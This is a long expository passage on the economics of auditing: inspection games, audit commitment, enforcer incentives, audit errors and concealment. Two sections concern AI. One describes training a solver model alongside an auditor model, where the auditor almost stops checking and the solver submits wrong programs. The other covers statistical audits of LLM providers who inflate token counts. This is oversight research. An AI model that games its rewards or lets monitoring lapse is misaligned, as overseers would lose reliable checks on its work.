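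When some claims are worth more than others, the principal has to audit the valuable ones more often to make all lies equally attractive. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, an agent who falsely reports type i receives a payment and, if audited, pays a penalty. To hold the expected payoff from this lie down to u, the principal must audit such reports with probability

pᵢ = (paymentᵢ − u) / penaltyᵢ.

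For example, suppose the payments are 1, 2 and 3, and each penalty exceeds the corresponding payment by 1.5. The lowest type can get 1 honestly. To make every lie worth 1 as well, the principal audits none of the lowest claims, 29% of the middle ones and 44% of the highest.

At exactly these rates, the lowest type is indifferent between lying and honesty, and the paper assumes that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the principal. In its example, two types are equally common, the payments are 1 and 2, the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, and each audit costs 1. If the principal audits slightly more than 25% of the higher claims, everyone is honest and the principal's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, the payoff can fall to 0.25. Since there may be no policy that reaches the best payoff, the paper looks for policies that come arbitrarily close to it.

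If nearly all agents deserve the highest payment, the principal may do better to let everyone claim it than to pay for audits that would stop false claims. This can happen here because the payments are given. Townsend could disregard contracts that allow false reports because the two sides chose the payments and could adjust them.

### When the number of audits is limited

An authority with a fixed staff cannot add an audit for every doubtful report. In *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) point out that each taxpayer's chance of an audit then depends on how other taxpayers behave, which they call a congestion effect.

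Congestion can make both honesty and fraud self-sustaining. Suppose a regulator can audit ten of 100 factories, and the penalty for faking a good report is 700. Filters cost 110 each for 40 of the factories and 60 each for the rest. If those 40 admit their poor results, the regulator can audit a sixth of the remaining reports. Faking would then lose any of the 40 about 12 on average, so they all stay honest. But if all 40 fake, the regulator receives 100 good reports and can audit only a tenth of them. Faking would then gain each of the 40 an average of 31, so none has a reason to stop.

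The regulator could avoid the second outcome by committing to audit 15% of good reports, however many there are. None of the 40 factories would then fake a good report, and the regulator would carry out only nine audits. It would still need the capacity for 15, in case every factory sent in a good report, because otherwise the threat of audit would not be credible.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* compares fixed rates of this kind with adaptive rules, under which the principal sees the overall pattern of reports before deciding how often to audit each kind of report. If the principal pays for each audit, adaptive rules do no better than fixed rates when the population is so large that no single agent can change the overall pattern and penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed sum meets the second condition.

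The proof uses the fact that agents care only about the audit probabilities they end up facing. Any pattern of reports that can persist under an adaptive rule can also persist under fixed rates set at the same probabilities. An adaptive rule can also prevent bad patterns by threatening to audit everyone if they appear. But when penalties satisfy the second assumption, fixed rates set slightly above the point of indifference can prevent those patterns too.

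This equivalence applies when the principal can buy as many audits as it needs. With a fixed budget, a plan made in advance may reserve more audits for one kind of claim than there turn out to be claims of that kind, so the paper studies only adaptive rules for that case. If the budget is too small, even adaptive rules cannot rule out an outcome in which everyone claims the higher payment. With 100 agents, payments of 1 and 2, and a penalty of 4, this is true of any budget of 25 audits or fewer. The principal's best option is then to use all its audits on those claims.

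### Giving less to agents who escape an audit

A principal that is short of auditors can also make lying less profitable by changing what it gives out. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) gives the example of a regulator handing out free carbon permits. Every firm wants as many as possible, but the right number for each depends on what it would cost that firm to cut emissions, which only the firm knows. The regulator can verify the claims of at most k of the n firms, perfectly and at no further cost.

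The best policy has a cutoff. A firm that claims less than the cutoff receives the cutoff amount and is never audited. The regulator audits some of the firms that claim more, and is more likely to audit larger claims. An audited firm receives its full claim if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Unaudited firms above the cutoff generally receive less than they claimed.

Brzustowski and Erlanson solve a case with two firms and one audit, where each firm's ideal amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For one particular way of measuring the regulator's loss from giving the wrong amount, the cutoff is about 0.16, and their formulas give these figures:

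| Amount claimed | Chance of an audit | Received if an audit confirms the claim | Received without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | no audit | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 82% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A false claim is worth 0.16 on average in every row, so no lie is better than another. Honest firms that make large claims benefit from an audit because they receive more after it, like the honest borrowers in Border and Sobel's schemes. The result assumes that firms' ideal amounts are independent of one another, that the regulator commits to the policy, and that the regulator's loss grows at a constant or increasing rate as the amount moves away from the ideal. A further condition on the loss ensures that larger claims are audited more often.

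The regulator does at least as well when the numbers of firms and auditors grow in proportion, because the share of firms making large claims becomes more predictable. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that as the number of firms approaches infinity, a fixed capacity becomes equivalent to a constant price per audit. Costly state verification is therefore a limiting case of their model.

The rule for dividing a limited sum also affects how many audits are necessary. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) studies an estate that is too small to meet all the claims on it. Under constrained equal awards, everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claim. Suppose two people share 60, and each can claim 40 or 80. This rule gives each of them 30 whatever they claim, so neither has a reason to exaggerate. Under proportional division, someone entitled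 to 40 could gain 10 by claiming 80. The paper proves that when each claim is either high or low, constrained equal awards needs the fewest audits on average, among the rules the paper counts as admissible, to make honesty a best choice for every claimant whatever the others do. The proof assumes that audits are perfect and simultaneous.

### Limits with an escape clause

Many organisations let people spend up to a limit without questions and investigate only requests to exceed it. A company may give a division manager a budget and review the documents only if the manager asks for more. Since 2010, Germany's fiscal rule has allowed exceptions, with parliament's approval, for natural disasters and other emergencies outside the government's control.

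Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, model a manager who knows how much spending is justified but always wants somewhat more than headquarters would choose. Headquarters cannot use bonuses or fines. It can only decide what to allow and when to pay for an audit, which reveals the truth without error. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause, under which headquarters audits the largest requests. These audits let it approve the right amount for managers who need to exceed the limit, and prevent others from imitating them. It is never best to audit everyone, however cheap audits are.

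Halac and Yared assume that the principal either always or never audits a given request. Brzustowski and Erlanson allow random audits in the special case where the agent always wants as much as possible. In an example with an audit cost of about 0.13, their formulas imply that under the best rule without random audits, the principal checks every claim above 0.5 and gives everyone else 0.18. With random audits, the principal can start checking at 0.33 and give the others 0.20. The chance of an audit rises gradually with the claim and never exceeds 77%. Random auditing reduces the share of agents audited from 50% to 37%, even though a wider range of claims can be audited.

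Halac and Yared find that if audits are more expensive, headquarters may do better to audit only requests of intermediate size. Managers with the greatest needs then spend without an audit, which saves money but gives managers in the middle a reason to imitate them. To discourage this, headquarters must make the unaudited spending level so high that even managers who like to overspend would rather accept an audit and a smaller budget. Headquarters must therefore commit to approving spending that it knows is excessive. The rule fails if headquarters can revise the budget after seeing whether the manager asks for an audit and what the audit finds. In that case, a limit with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile.

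## What happens when the auditor cannot commit to auditing?

Headquarters wants to revise the budget in that case because the threat of an audit has already produced honest reports. Any audit rule that makes everyone honest creates the same temptation, because auditors then find no misreporting. But if factories expect the regulator to cancel the audits, they have a reason to fake again.

To escape this circle, the principal must be able to commit, which means binding itself in advance to an audit rule and following it after seeing the reports. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, argue that taxpayers will ignore an announced audit policy if they can see that the authority will later want to abandon it. They call such announcements "empty threats" and study what happens without them.

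### The inspection game

Suppose every factory sends in a good report, but some have installed filters and others have faked their figures. Faking saves a factory 50. An audit costs the regulator 10 and is always accurate. A factory caught faking must install the filters after all, so it loses the 50 it had saved, and it also pays a fine of 150 to the treasury. Each fake does 40 of damage unless the regulator catches it. The payoffs, compared with an honest factory that nobody audits, are:

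| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory installs filters | factory 0, regulator −10 | factory 0, regulator 0 |
| Factory fakes | factory −150, regulator −10 | factory 50, regulator −40 |

In every cell, one side would gain by changing its choice. If factories are honest, the regulator prefers not to audit, but if it doesn't audit, factories prefer to fake. If they fake, the regulator prefers to audit, and then factories prefer to be honest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own, so the only one here has both sides randomizing.

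For the regulator to be willing to audit some reports and skip others, both must cost it the same on average. An audit costs 10 and prevents 40 of damage if the report is false, so exactly 25% of reports must be false. For factories to be willing either to fake or to be honest, the audit probability q must satisfy 50(1 − q) = 150q, which gives 25% as well. In general,

share of factories faking = cost of an audit / value of a catch,

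audit probability = gain from faking / (gain from faking + fine).

The fine appears only in the second formula. Raising it from 150 to 350 halves the audit rate, but a quarter of factories still fake.

| Change | Share faking | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Fine from 150 to 350 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gain from faking from 50 to 100 | 25% | 40% |
| Cost of an audit from 10 to 5 | 12.5% | 25% |
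| Value of a catch from 40 to 80 | 12.5% | 25% |

The regulator catches fewer fakes under the higher fine, so undetected fakes rise from about 19% of reports to about 22%. The extra damage cancels out what the regulator saves on audits, so its average loss remains 10 per report.

A regulator that could commit to auditing slightly more than 25% of reports would do much better. No factory would fake, and the regulator would lose only the 2.5 per report it spends on audits. A fine of 350 would reduce this to 1.25. Becker's advice to replace audits with heavier penalties therefore works for this regulator, but without commitment the same penalties deter nobody.

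### Does the penalty affect crime?

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) drew this conclusion about crime in general. Police respond to what drivers do, so a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, the way someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain. Tsebelis called this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" and found examples of it in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations. A sequel, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), applies the argument to the two usual remedies for crime, heavier penalties and better social conditions. Better social conditions reduce the gain from crime by giving people better honest opportunities, but in the inspection game this, like a heavier penalty, would change only how often the police enforce the law.

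The articles drew many replies, but Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, judged that the critique had survived them. One lasting doubt is whether a factory would randomize as the equilibrium requires. At an audit rate of 25%, it does equally well whether it fakes or not, so it has no particular reason to fake with a probability of exactly 25%. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, find such an equilibrium unconvincing as a description of tax evaders. They prefer John Harsanyi's interpretation, in which people differ slightly in ways that others cannot see, and each has a definite best choice.

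Factories may well differ in how much they gain from faking. Suppose the gains are spread evenly between 20 and 80. With a fine of 150, the regulator ends up auditing about 30% of reports, and the quarter of factories with the most to gain fake theirs. With a fine of 350, it audits about 16%, and the same factories fake. The higher fine doesn't change the amount of fraud, even though no factory decides at random whether to fake.

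Tsebelis's result is exact only when every audit costs the same and brings the same benefit. If the cost of an audit varies evenly between 5 and 15, the regulator checks the cheapest cases first. With a higher fine, it needs fewer audits, so the last one it carries out costs less and is worthwhile at a lower rate of fraud. Raising the fine from 150 to 350 lowers the share of factories faking from about 19% to about 16%.

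Chiarini and Marzano's main objection to Tsebelis's argument is that the auditor often gains from the penalty too. In their tax game, the authority keeps the fines. If the regulator in the factory example did the same, catching a faker would be worth 190 to it at a fine of 150, and only about 5% of factories would fake. At a fine of 350, under 3% would. Raising the fine would still cut the audit rate from 25% to 12.5%. Chiarini and Marzano believe that the two sides' payoffs must be linked in this way for other crimes too, but they show it only for tax. A police officer doesn't obviously gain anything when a burglar's sentence is doubled, so Tsebelis's argument is harder to dismiss in that case.

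### Auditing tax returns without commitment

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde had already included the authority's share of the penalty in a model of income tax. In their model, taxpayers have either high or low incomes, and the authority maximizes taxes and fines minus the cost of audits. It sees each return before deciding whether to audit. Some taxpayers are "habitual compliers", who report truthfully whatever the incentives, and the rest cheat when they expect to gain from it.

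As with loans, the authority audits only low reports. If the two tax bills are T_H and T_L, the fine is F and an audit costs c, auditing a low report breaks even when the chance that it is false equals

c / (T_H − T_L + F).

Suppose half of taxpayers have high incomes and owe 30, while the other half owe 10. The fine is 20, an audit costs 10, and half of each group always report honestly. In equilibrium, a quarter of low reports are false, so about 17% of all taxpayers cheat. If taxpayers are risk-neutral, the authority audits half of the low reports. Doubling the fine to 40 reduces cheating to 10% of taxpayers and the share of low reports audited to a third.

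If an audit costs 12 instead of 10, the share of taxpayers who cheat rises to about 21%. The authority still audits half of low reports, but there are more of them, so it carries out more audits in total. If the tax on high incomes rises from 30 to 40, the share who cheat falls to 12.5%. A higher tax makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes catching a cheat more valuable to the authority. Graetz and colleagues show that the second effect is stronger whatever taxpayers' attitude to risk.

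Graetz and colleagues also consider the complaint, made at the time by the head of the US tax authority, that fewer people were habitually honest. In their example, if every habitual complier became willing to cheat, the share of taxpayers who cheat would stay at 17%, because there would be twice as many potential cheats but each would be half as likely to cheat. This is true as long as more than a third of taxpayers are willing to cheat. With fewer than that, auditing never pays, so everyone willing to cheat does, and any further decline in honesty adds to evasion. They call the result provocative and warn against basing policy on it, partly because a limited audit budget could overturn it.

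### Keeping the promise to audit

The most direct remedy is a quota of random audits that the auditor must carry out even if it expects to find nothing. The US tax authority did something similar in its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which checked a random sample of tax returns line by line. Graetz and colleagues explain that the program's main purpose was to help decide which other returns to audit. Random audits that serve such a purpose are easier to defend in a budget review because they produce information even when everyone is honest.

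A regulator might also keep its promise to audit because it wants to protect its reputation. Suppose factories stay honest as long as the regulator audits just over 25% of reports, but return permanently to the equilibrium of the inspection game once it stops. Cancelling the audits saves 2.5 per report this year, but from next year the regulator loses 10 per report instead of 2.5. It will keep auditing if it gives next year's losses at least a quarter of the weight of this year's. But factories must be able to see how often it audits. If they take five years to notice that the audits have stopped, the regulator must give each year at least three quarters of the weight of the year before.

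*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two further remedies from research on supervision. A principal who cannot commit can hand the audits to a supervisor who is rewarded separately for doing them, although the supervisor may then collude with the agents. A principal can also arrange violations to test whether the supervisor finds them, as David Rahman proposed in 2012. In the factory example, the regulator could plant false reports and pay its auditors for each one they find. If the payment is 400, an audit costing 10 is worthwhile once 2.5% of reports are false, even if every real factory is honest.

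### Paying the enforcers

A supervisor's pay can also depend on real offences. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) quotes Becker and Stigler (1974), whose *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* considers two ways to motivate enforcers. One punishes corruption and signs of weak enforcement, and the other, "which we think is preferable, rewards success." In the inspection game, either would reduce fraud if it widened the gap between what an enforcer earns for catching a fake and for missing one. Doubling that gap halves the share of factories that fake.

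Becker and Stigler even proposed that private firms should investigate offences, prosecute offenders and keep the fines. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, point out that England used a similar system for centuries, paying bounties for convictions and dividing fines between the Crown and the enforcer. They argue that it leads to too much enforcement. A public enforcer can set a high fine in order to investigate less, as Becker recommended, but a private enforcer collects the fine from each conviction, so a higher fine gives it a reason to investigate more.

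In Landes and Posner's model, a higher fine raises the chance of conviction, whereas in the inspection game it lowers the chance of an audit, even if the auditor keeps the fine. The results differ because enforcers spend money on different things. Landes and Posner assume that the chance of conviction depends on spending per offence, so it is worth spending more on each offence when a conviction brings in more. In the inspection game, the auditor pays a fixed amount to check a report that may well be honest, and a larger share of checks find nothing as fraud becomes rarer.

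Rewards for catching offenders can also give enforcers a reason to let crime continue. Suppose an auditor receives 40 for each catch, bears none of the damage from fraud and can commit to an audit rate. If it audits just under 25% of reports, every factory fakes and the auditor makes about 7.5 per report. If it audits just over 25%, nobody fakes and it loses 2.5, so it will choose the lower rate. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops this argument, crediting an earlier paper by Polinsky, that enforcers paid by the number of detections may avoid monitoring closely because strong deterrence would reduce their revenue.

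Enforcers can also take bribes. A factory caught faking in the example would pay up to 200 to avoid the fine and the cost of the filters, while the inspector would earn only 40 by reporting it. Any bribe between these amounts leaves both better off, and a heavier fine gives them more to share. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) note that rewarding inspectors for reporting violations makes bribes less attractive, because an inspector who takes a bribe gives up the reward. The reward would have to be at least 200 to prevent bribery here, but a reward that large would also tempt a dishonest inspector to accuse honest factories. Polinsky and Shavell consider framing innocent people worse than extorting money from them.

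### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two AI models that train together. The solver answers questions, and the auditor decides whether to challenge each answer. In the basic theory, a challenge leads to a check that is accurate but takes a lot of resources, such as a debate in front of a judge. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

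The solver gains Ω from giving a bad answer, for instance because earlier training favoured answers that sound convincing. It receives r_A if a check finds the answer good or if nobody checks, and r_M if a check finds it bad. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for every challenge and loses a further r_fp if the answer was good. Good answers pay better for the solver when the audit probability multiplied by (r_A − r_M) exceeds Ω. Challenging an answer pays for the auditor when bad answers are common enough. The equilibrium is

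share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

audit probability = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

With Ω = 50, r_A − r_M = 200, r_catch = 40, r_audit = 10 and r_fp = 0, these formulas give the factory result: 75% of answers are good and the audit probability is 25%. Again, punishing the solver more severely reduces only the audit probability. Penalising the auditor by 10 for each challenge to a good answer would lower the share of good answers to 60%. The paper doesn't present the formulas as new, and it adds that models learning in small steps may never settle at this equilibrium.

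A controller therefore adjusts the rewards during training. It chooses one of eight sets of rewards, the solver and auditor train on that set for a while, and the controller then measures their joint performance on separate problems. It tends to return to sets that have done well recently, but keeps trying those whose performance is still uncertain. The aim is to keep the solver's answers good without letting the auditor stop checking.

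In the experiment, the solver and the auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained, which amounts to honestly reporting a poor result. The auditor could then write one test that it expected the program to fail. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests to check whether each program was correct. They scored the pair 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong one that it caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that it missed.

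Training lasted 80 rounds. On 200 held-out problems with eight attempts at each, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program changed as follows:

| Training method | Wrong programs, share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Rewards adjusted during training | 0.286 |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

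Adjusting the rewards cut wrong programs by 52% compared with the best alternative. Much of the reduction came from abstaining on hard problems. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer the problems it would have skipped, it failed 86% of the time, compared with 58% over all problems, so it chose fairly well when to abstain. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining learned to abstain on 97.5% of samples, which removed nearly all the errors but also nearly all the useful work.

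With fixed default rewards, the auditor had almost stopped auditing midway through training, when it declined to challenge 99.7% of the time. Under these rewards, the solver received 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining, 0.1 for an undetected wrong program and −1 for a detected one. If the auditor catches every wrong program, the solver should attempt only problems it has at least a 55% chance of solving. If the auditor catches none, a wrong program earns the same reward as abstaining, so the solver should attempt every problem.

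Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mechanism in their theory, in which the auditor has less reason to check a more reliable solver. That may be only part of the explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples on held-out problems were still wrong programs, so the auditor had many errors left to find. Under the default rewards, the auditor also lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for declining to challenge a wrong program. An auditor that was bad at writing tests could have learned not to challenge programs for that reason alone.

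The evidence for adjusting rewards is also thin. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be luck. The researchers tried only two fixed sets of rewards with the solver and auditor together, and another fixed set might have worked as well as the changing rewards. The benchmark's tests also let them reward correct programs directly, so an undetected wrong program earned the solver only a tenth of what a correct one did. A principal who must pay to learn the truth cannot reward the two differently without an audit, so a factory that fakes successfully gets the whole permit.

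On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a different coding benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems, and the pair's total score was lower than the untrained model's. The score was lower partly because a wrong program that the auditor catches is worth five times as much as an honest abstention.

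For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a form of commitment that they haven't tried. A judge would review every answer the auditor challenges and a random share of the rest, and would penalise both models for errors the auditor missed. Neither model would know in advance which answers the judge would review. The auditor could then no longer protect a bad answer by keeping quiet, but the penalties would still have to be large enough to deter bad answers. If Ω is 50 and the judge reviews 10% of unchallenged answers, r_A − r_M must exceed 500 to deter them when the auditor challenges nothing, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

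## What if audits make mistakes, or the agent can hide the fraud?

Auditors can miss a false report or reject a true one, and both mistakes make improving less attractive relative to faking. In the factory example, the penalty needed to make improving the better choice rises by the same amount whether the detection rate falls from 80% to 72% or the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, ask why reducing such errors is valuable to society and how it affects the best probability and size of penalties. In the factory example, one benefit is that the regulator can audit less often. Suppose the penalty cannot exceed 1,000. To make improving as attractive as faking, the regulator must audit 8.3% of reports if auditors wrongly reject 20% of true reports, but only 6.4% if they wrongly reject 2%. If the less accurate audits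 cost 20 each, the regulator would save money by switching to the more accurate ones at any price below 26.

### Penalties that are too heavy for honest factories

A heavier penalty can make up for missed fraud, but it cannot always make up for false alarms, because honest factories sometimes have to pay it too. A factory that installs filters expects to gain B − c − pa(B + F). If F is large enough, this is negative, and the factory does better to admit its high emissions and go without the permit. Installing filters is therefore the best choice only if

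(c − k) / p(d − a) ≤ B + F ≤ (B − c) / pa.

| False-alarm rate | Lowest penalty that produces improvement | Highest penalty that produces improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 588 | no limit |
| 2% | 605 | 19,900 |
| 10% | 686 | 3,900 |
| 20% | 817 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 1,233 |
| 40% | none | none |

With a false-alarm rate of 40%, installing the filters is better for the factory than faking only if the penalty is at least 1,275, but any penalty above 900 makes installing them worse than admitting its emissions. The factory therefore never installs the filters, although they cost 60 and the permit is worth 100. It fakes if the penalty is below about 1,088 and admits its emissions if the penalty is higher.

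More frequent audits don't help. Some penalty produces improvement only if

a / d ≤ (B − c) / (B − k),

and the audit probability does not appear in this condition. Doubling the number of audits doubles the expected losses of honest and dishonest factories alike. In the example, the right-hand side is 40/95, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 42% of the detection rate, or about 34% when auditors catch 80% of fakes. If the filters cost 80 instead of 60, the limit falls to about 17%. False alarms therefore do the most damage where honest work is only slightly profitable.

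### Wrongful penalties in loan contracts

False alarms also affect which contracts people are willing to sign. In models of costly state verification with perfect audits, a lender can check a few low reports at random and threaten liars with heavy losses that honest borrowers never face. If a check might contradict a true report, however, honest borrowers have reason to prefer a smaller penalty. Duncan and Nolan (2017) show in *Disputes, Debt and Equity* that the best contract for a risk-averse borrower then often resembles standard debt, with moderate penalties and a check on every low report.

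For example, suppose a borrower earns either 100 or 60, and owes 50 in the first case and 20 in the second. The borrower's utility is the square root of the money they keep, and a check always exposes a lie. If the lender takes 60, a low earner's entire income, from a borrower caught lying, it needs to check only 72% of low reports to keep high earners honest. If it takes only the 50 that a high earner owes, it must check every low report.

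If checks never contradict a true report, an honest borrower keeps 40 under either contract, so the one with fewer checks is better. If checks wrongly contradict 10% of true low reports, an honest low earner has a 7% chance of losing everything under random checks. When every low report is checked, the chance of a wrongful penalty is 10%, but the penalized borrower still keeps 10. This risk-averse borrower values the contract with random checks as much as a certain 34.5 and the one that checks every low report as much as a certain 36.1. Checking every low report is therefore better as long as a check costs less than about 6. A risk-neutral borrower would expect to keep 37 under both contracts and would have no reason to pay for the extra checks.

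Duncan and Nolan make a similar argument. Even when the lender already checks nearly every low report, checking slightly more of them lets it reduce the penalty, which makes mistakes less harmful. When the borrower's income is very low, this benefit outweighs the cost of the extra checks. When income is higher, the borrower needs less relief, and a fixed repayment with no checks is better. This answers Townsend's worry about debt contracts. Random checks are cheaper than the ones in a debt contract, but they require penalties that an honest borrower may be afraid to accept.

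A legal limit on penalties would not have the same effect. In an earlier version of *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, Duncan and Nolan (2014) point out that if audits are perfect, the two sides want the heaviest penalties the law allows, and random checks usually remain best. When audits make mistakes, the two sides prefer lighter penalties even without a legal limit. Mistakes also lead people to borrow less, because a wrongful penalty does more harm to someone with a large debt.

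### Collecting more evidence

A regulator with unreliable auditors can require a second audit. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 40%, at which no penalty produced improvement with a single audit, and the regulator now punishes a factory only if two independent audits both find its report false. It then punishes 64% of the false reports it audits and 16% of the true ones. The regulator misses more fraud, but false alarms fall by a much larger proportion, and any penalty between about 1,046 and 2,400 now leads the factory to install filters. The audits must be independent, because a second auditor who relies on the same faulty instrument as the first adds nothing.

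When an agent makes many reports, an auditor can keep collecting evidence until it is strong enough. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) designs an audit of this kind for companies that sell access to language models. These companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The customer sees the text but not how the model divided it into tokens, so a dishonest provider could claim that "Morocco" was three tokens when the model produced it as one.

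The auditor sends the provider one prompt after another. For each answer, it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported. Call the difference E. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λE).

The constant λ determines how strongly each answer affects the score. It must be small enough that an honest provider's score can never become negative. The auditor accuses the provider once the score passes 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false accusation. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. An honest provider's score stays at 1 on average because the positive and negative differences balance out. A score that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever passing 20.

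Suppose λ is 0.07, the value the researchers used for one of their models, and the provider adds one token to every answer. Without random variation, the score would grow by 7% per answer and pass 20, the threshold for a 5% limit on the chance of a false accusation, after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would pass 20 after 16 answers. If the auditor wants the chance of a false accusation to be at most 1%, the score must pass 100, which takes 69 answers with one extra token each. The auditor can therefore lower the limit from 5% to 1% by checking about 50% more answers.

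Artola Velasco and colleagues tried the test on simulated providers running three small language models. They audited an honest provider of each model 150 times, with up to 100 prompts per audit, and never made a false accusation. They caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, and sooner when the providers added more tokens. They have not tested real companies. The method also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, and a regulator might have to force companies to give an auditor access to them.

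The auditor can also apply the test to old bills, so a provider cannot escape it by becoming honest once the audit begins. But a provider that expects an audit could choose its lies more carefully. Some of the simulated providers reported extra tokens only when the model could plausibly have divided the text that way. The number of answers needed to catch them varied more, which made some audits longer.

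### Paying to hide the fraud

The factory, too, may be able to make its fraud harder to find. Suppose it can spend 10 on top of the cost of doctoring its readings, for instance on forging maintenance records to match them, and that this lowers the detection rate from 80% to 30%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the penalty:

| Penalty F | Improve | Fake openly | Fake and hide | Best choice |
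|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | fake openly |
| 605 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 63.9 | fake and hide |
| 1,000 | 37.8 | 7.0 | 52.0 | fake and hide |
| 1,600 | 36.6 | −41.0 | 34.0 | improve |

Hiding fraud lowers the chance of punishment by five percentage points, so it is profitable once B + F exceeds 200, which here means a penalty above 100. The regulator must raise the penalty from about 605 to 1,507 to make improving as attractive as hidden fraud, and from 1,088 to about 2,733 to make a factory that cannot profitably improve admit a poor result.

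Penalties between 100 and 1,507 don't lead any factory to install filters. They only make each faker spend 10 on hiding the fraud, and they may not raise more money than smaller penalties. A penalty of 99 brings in an average of 7.9 from each faker, but a penalty of 101 brings in only 3 because fakers have begun to hide the fraud.

*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) argues that this kind of spending is a reason not to set fines as high as possible. Suppose the factory has only 1,000 to lose and the regulator cannot afford more audits. At a penalty of 1,000, the factory fakes and spends 10 on hiding it. At a penalty just below 100, it still fakes but doesn't waste the 10. Becker's case for the largest possible fine assumed that fines cost society nothing, which is not true if offenders spend money to avoid them.

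Replacing heavy penalties with frequent audits would not solve the problem, because hiding is worthwhile whenever p(B + F) is above 20. Even if hiding were impossible, the regulator would need p(B + F) to be about 71 to make improving as attractive as faking, so any threat strong enough to deter open fraud also encourages hiding. With the penalty capped at 1,000, the regulator would have to audit 14.6% of reports instead of 6.4%.

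Making hiding more expensive may be easier. At the original penalty of 605, hiding saves a faker about 35 in expected losses. If tamper-proof meters raised the cost of hiding from 10 to 36, no factory would gain by hiding, and a penalty of 605 would again be enough to make improving as attractive as faking.

Concealment can also lead a more determined inspector to convict fewer people. Liu (2018), in *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond*, models an inspector who must reach a verdict from evidence that the person under inspection may have tried to conceal. Liu finds that, once both sides have adjusted to each other, an inspector who cares more about convicting the guilty may acquit more of the guilty and more of the innocent.

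### A lower penalty for confessing

Offenders have less reason to hide if they pay less when they confess. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) work out how large the discount should be. In their basic model, offenders keep whatever they gained from the offence. The enforcer examines people with probability p and fines the guilty an amount s. Anyone who confesses pays r instead and avoids the examination. If r equals the expected fine, ps, or is slightly less, offenders confess, because staying silent would cost them at least as much on average. The discount does not encourage more offences, since offenders still expect to pay about the same as before.

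Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people commit an offence, the fine is 1,000 and the enforcer examines 10% of people. Each offender then expects to lose 100. If the enforcer accepts just under 100 from anyone who confesses, all 200 confess, and it needs to examine only 10% of the other 800, or 80 people instead of 100. It still collects almost as much in fines. Risk-averse offenders also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a small chance of a heavy fine.

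The enforcer must still examine people who don't confess, even though every offender already has, so the scheme needs the same commitment as any audit rule that makes everyone honest.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several offences, the enforcer asks for a larger payment from people who confess to worse offences and examines them less often. Suppose the payment is 50 for a minor offence and 100 for a serious one, and the most anyone can pay in total is 1,000. The enforcer should examine 10% of people who deny any offence, 5.3% of those who confess to a minor one and nobody who confesses to a serious one. Someone guilty of the serious offence expects to lose 100 whatever they say. If they admit only to the minor offence, they pay 50 and have a 5.3% chance of losing the other 950.

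In the earlier factory example, a charge of 20 on honest poor reports led to fraud for the same reason. The factory expected to lose only 9 by faking, so it would have paid up to 9 to report honestly, but not 20.

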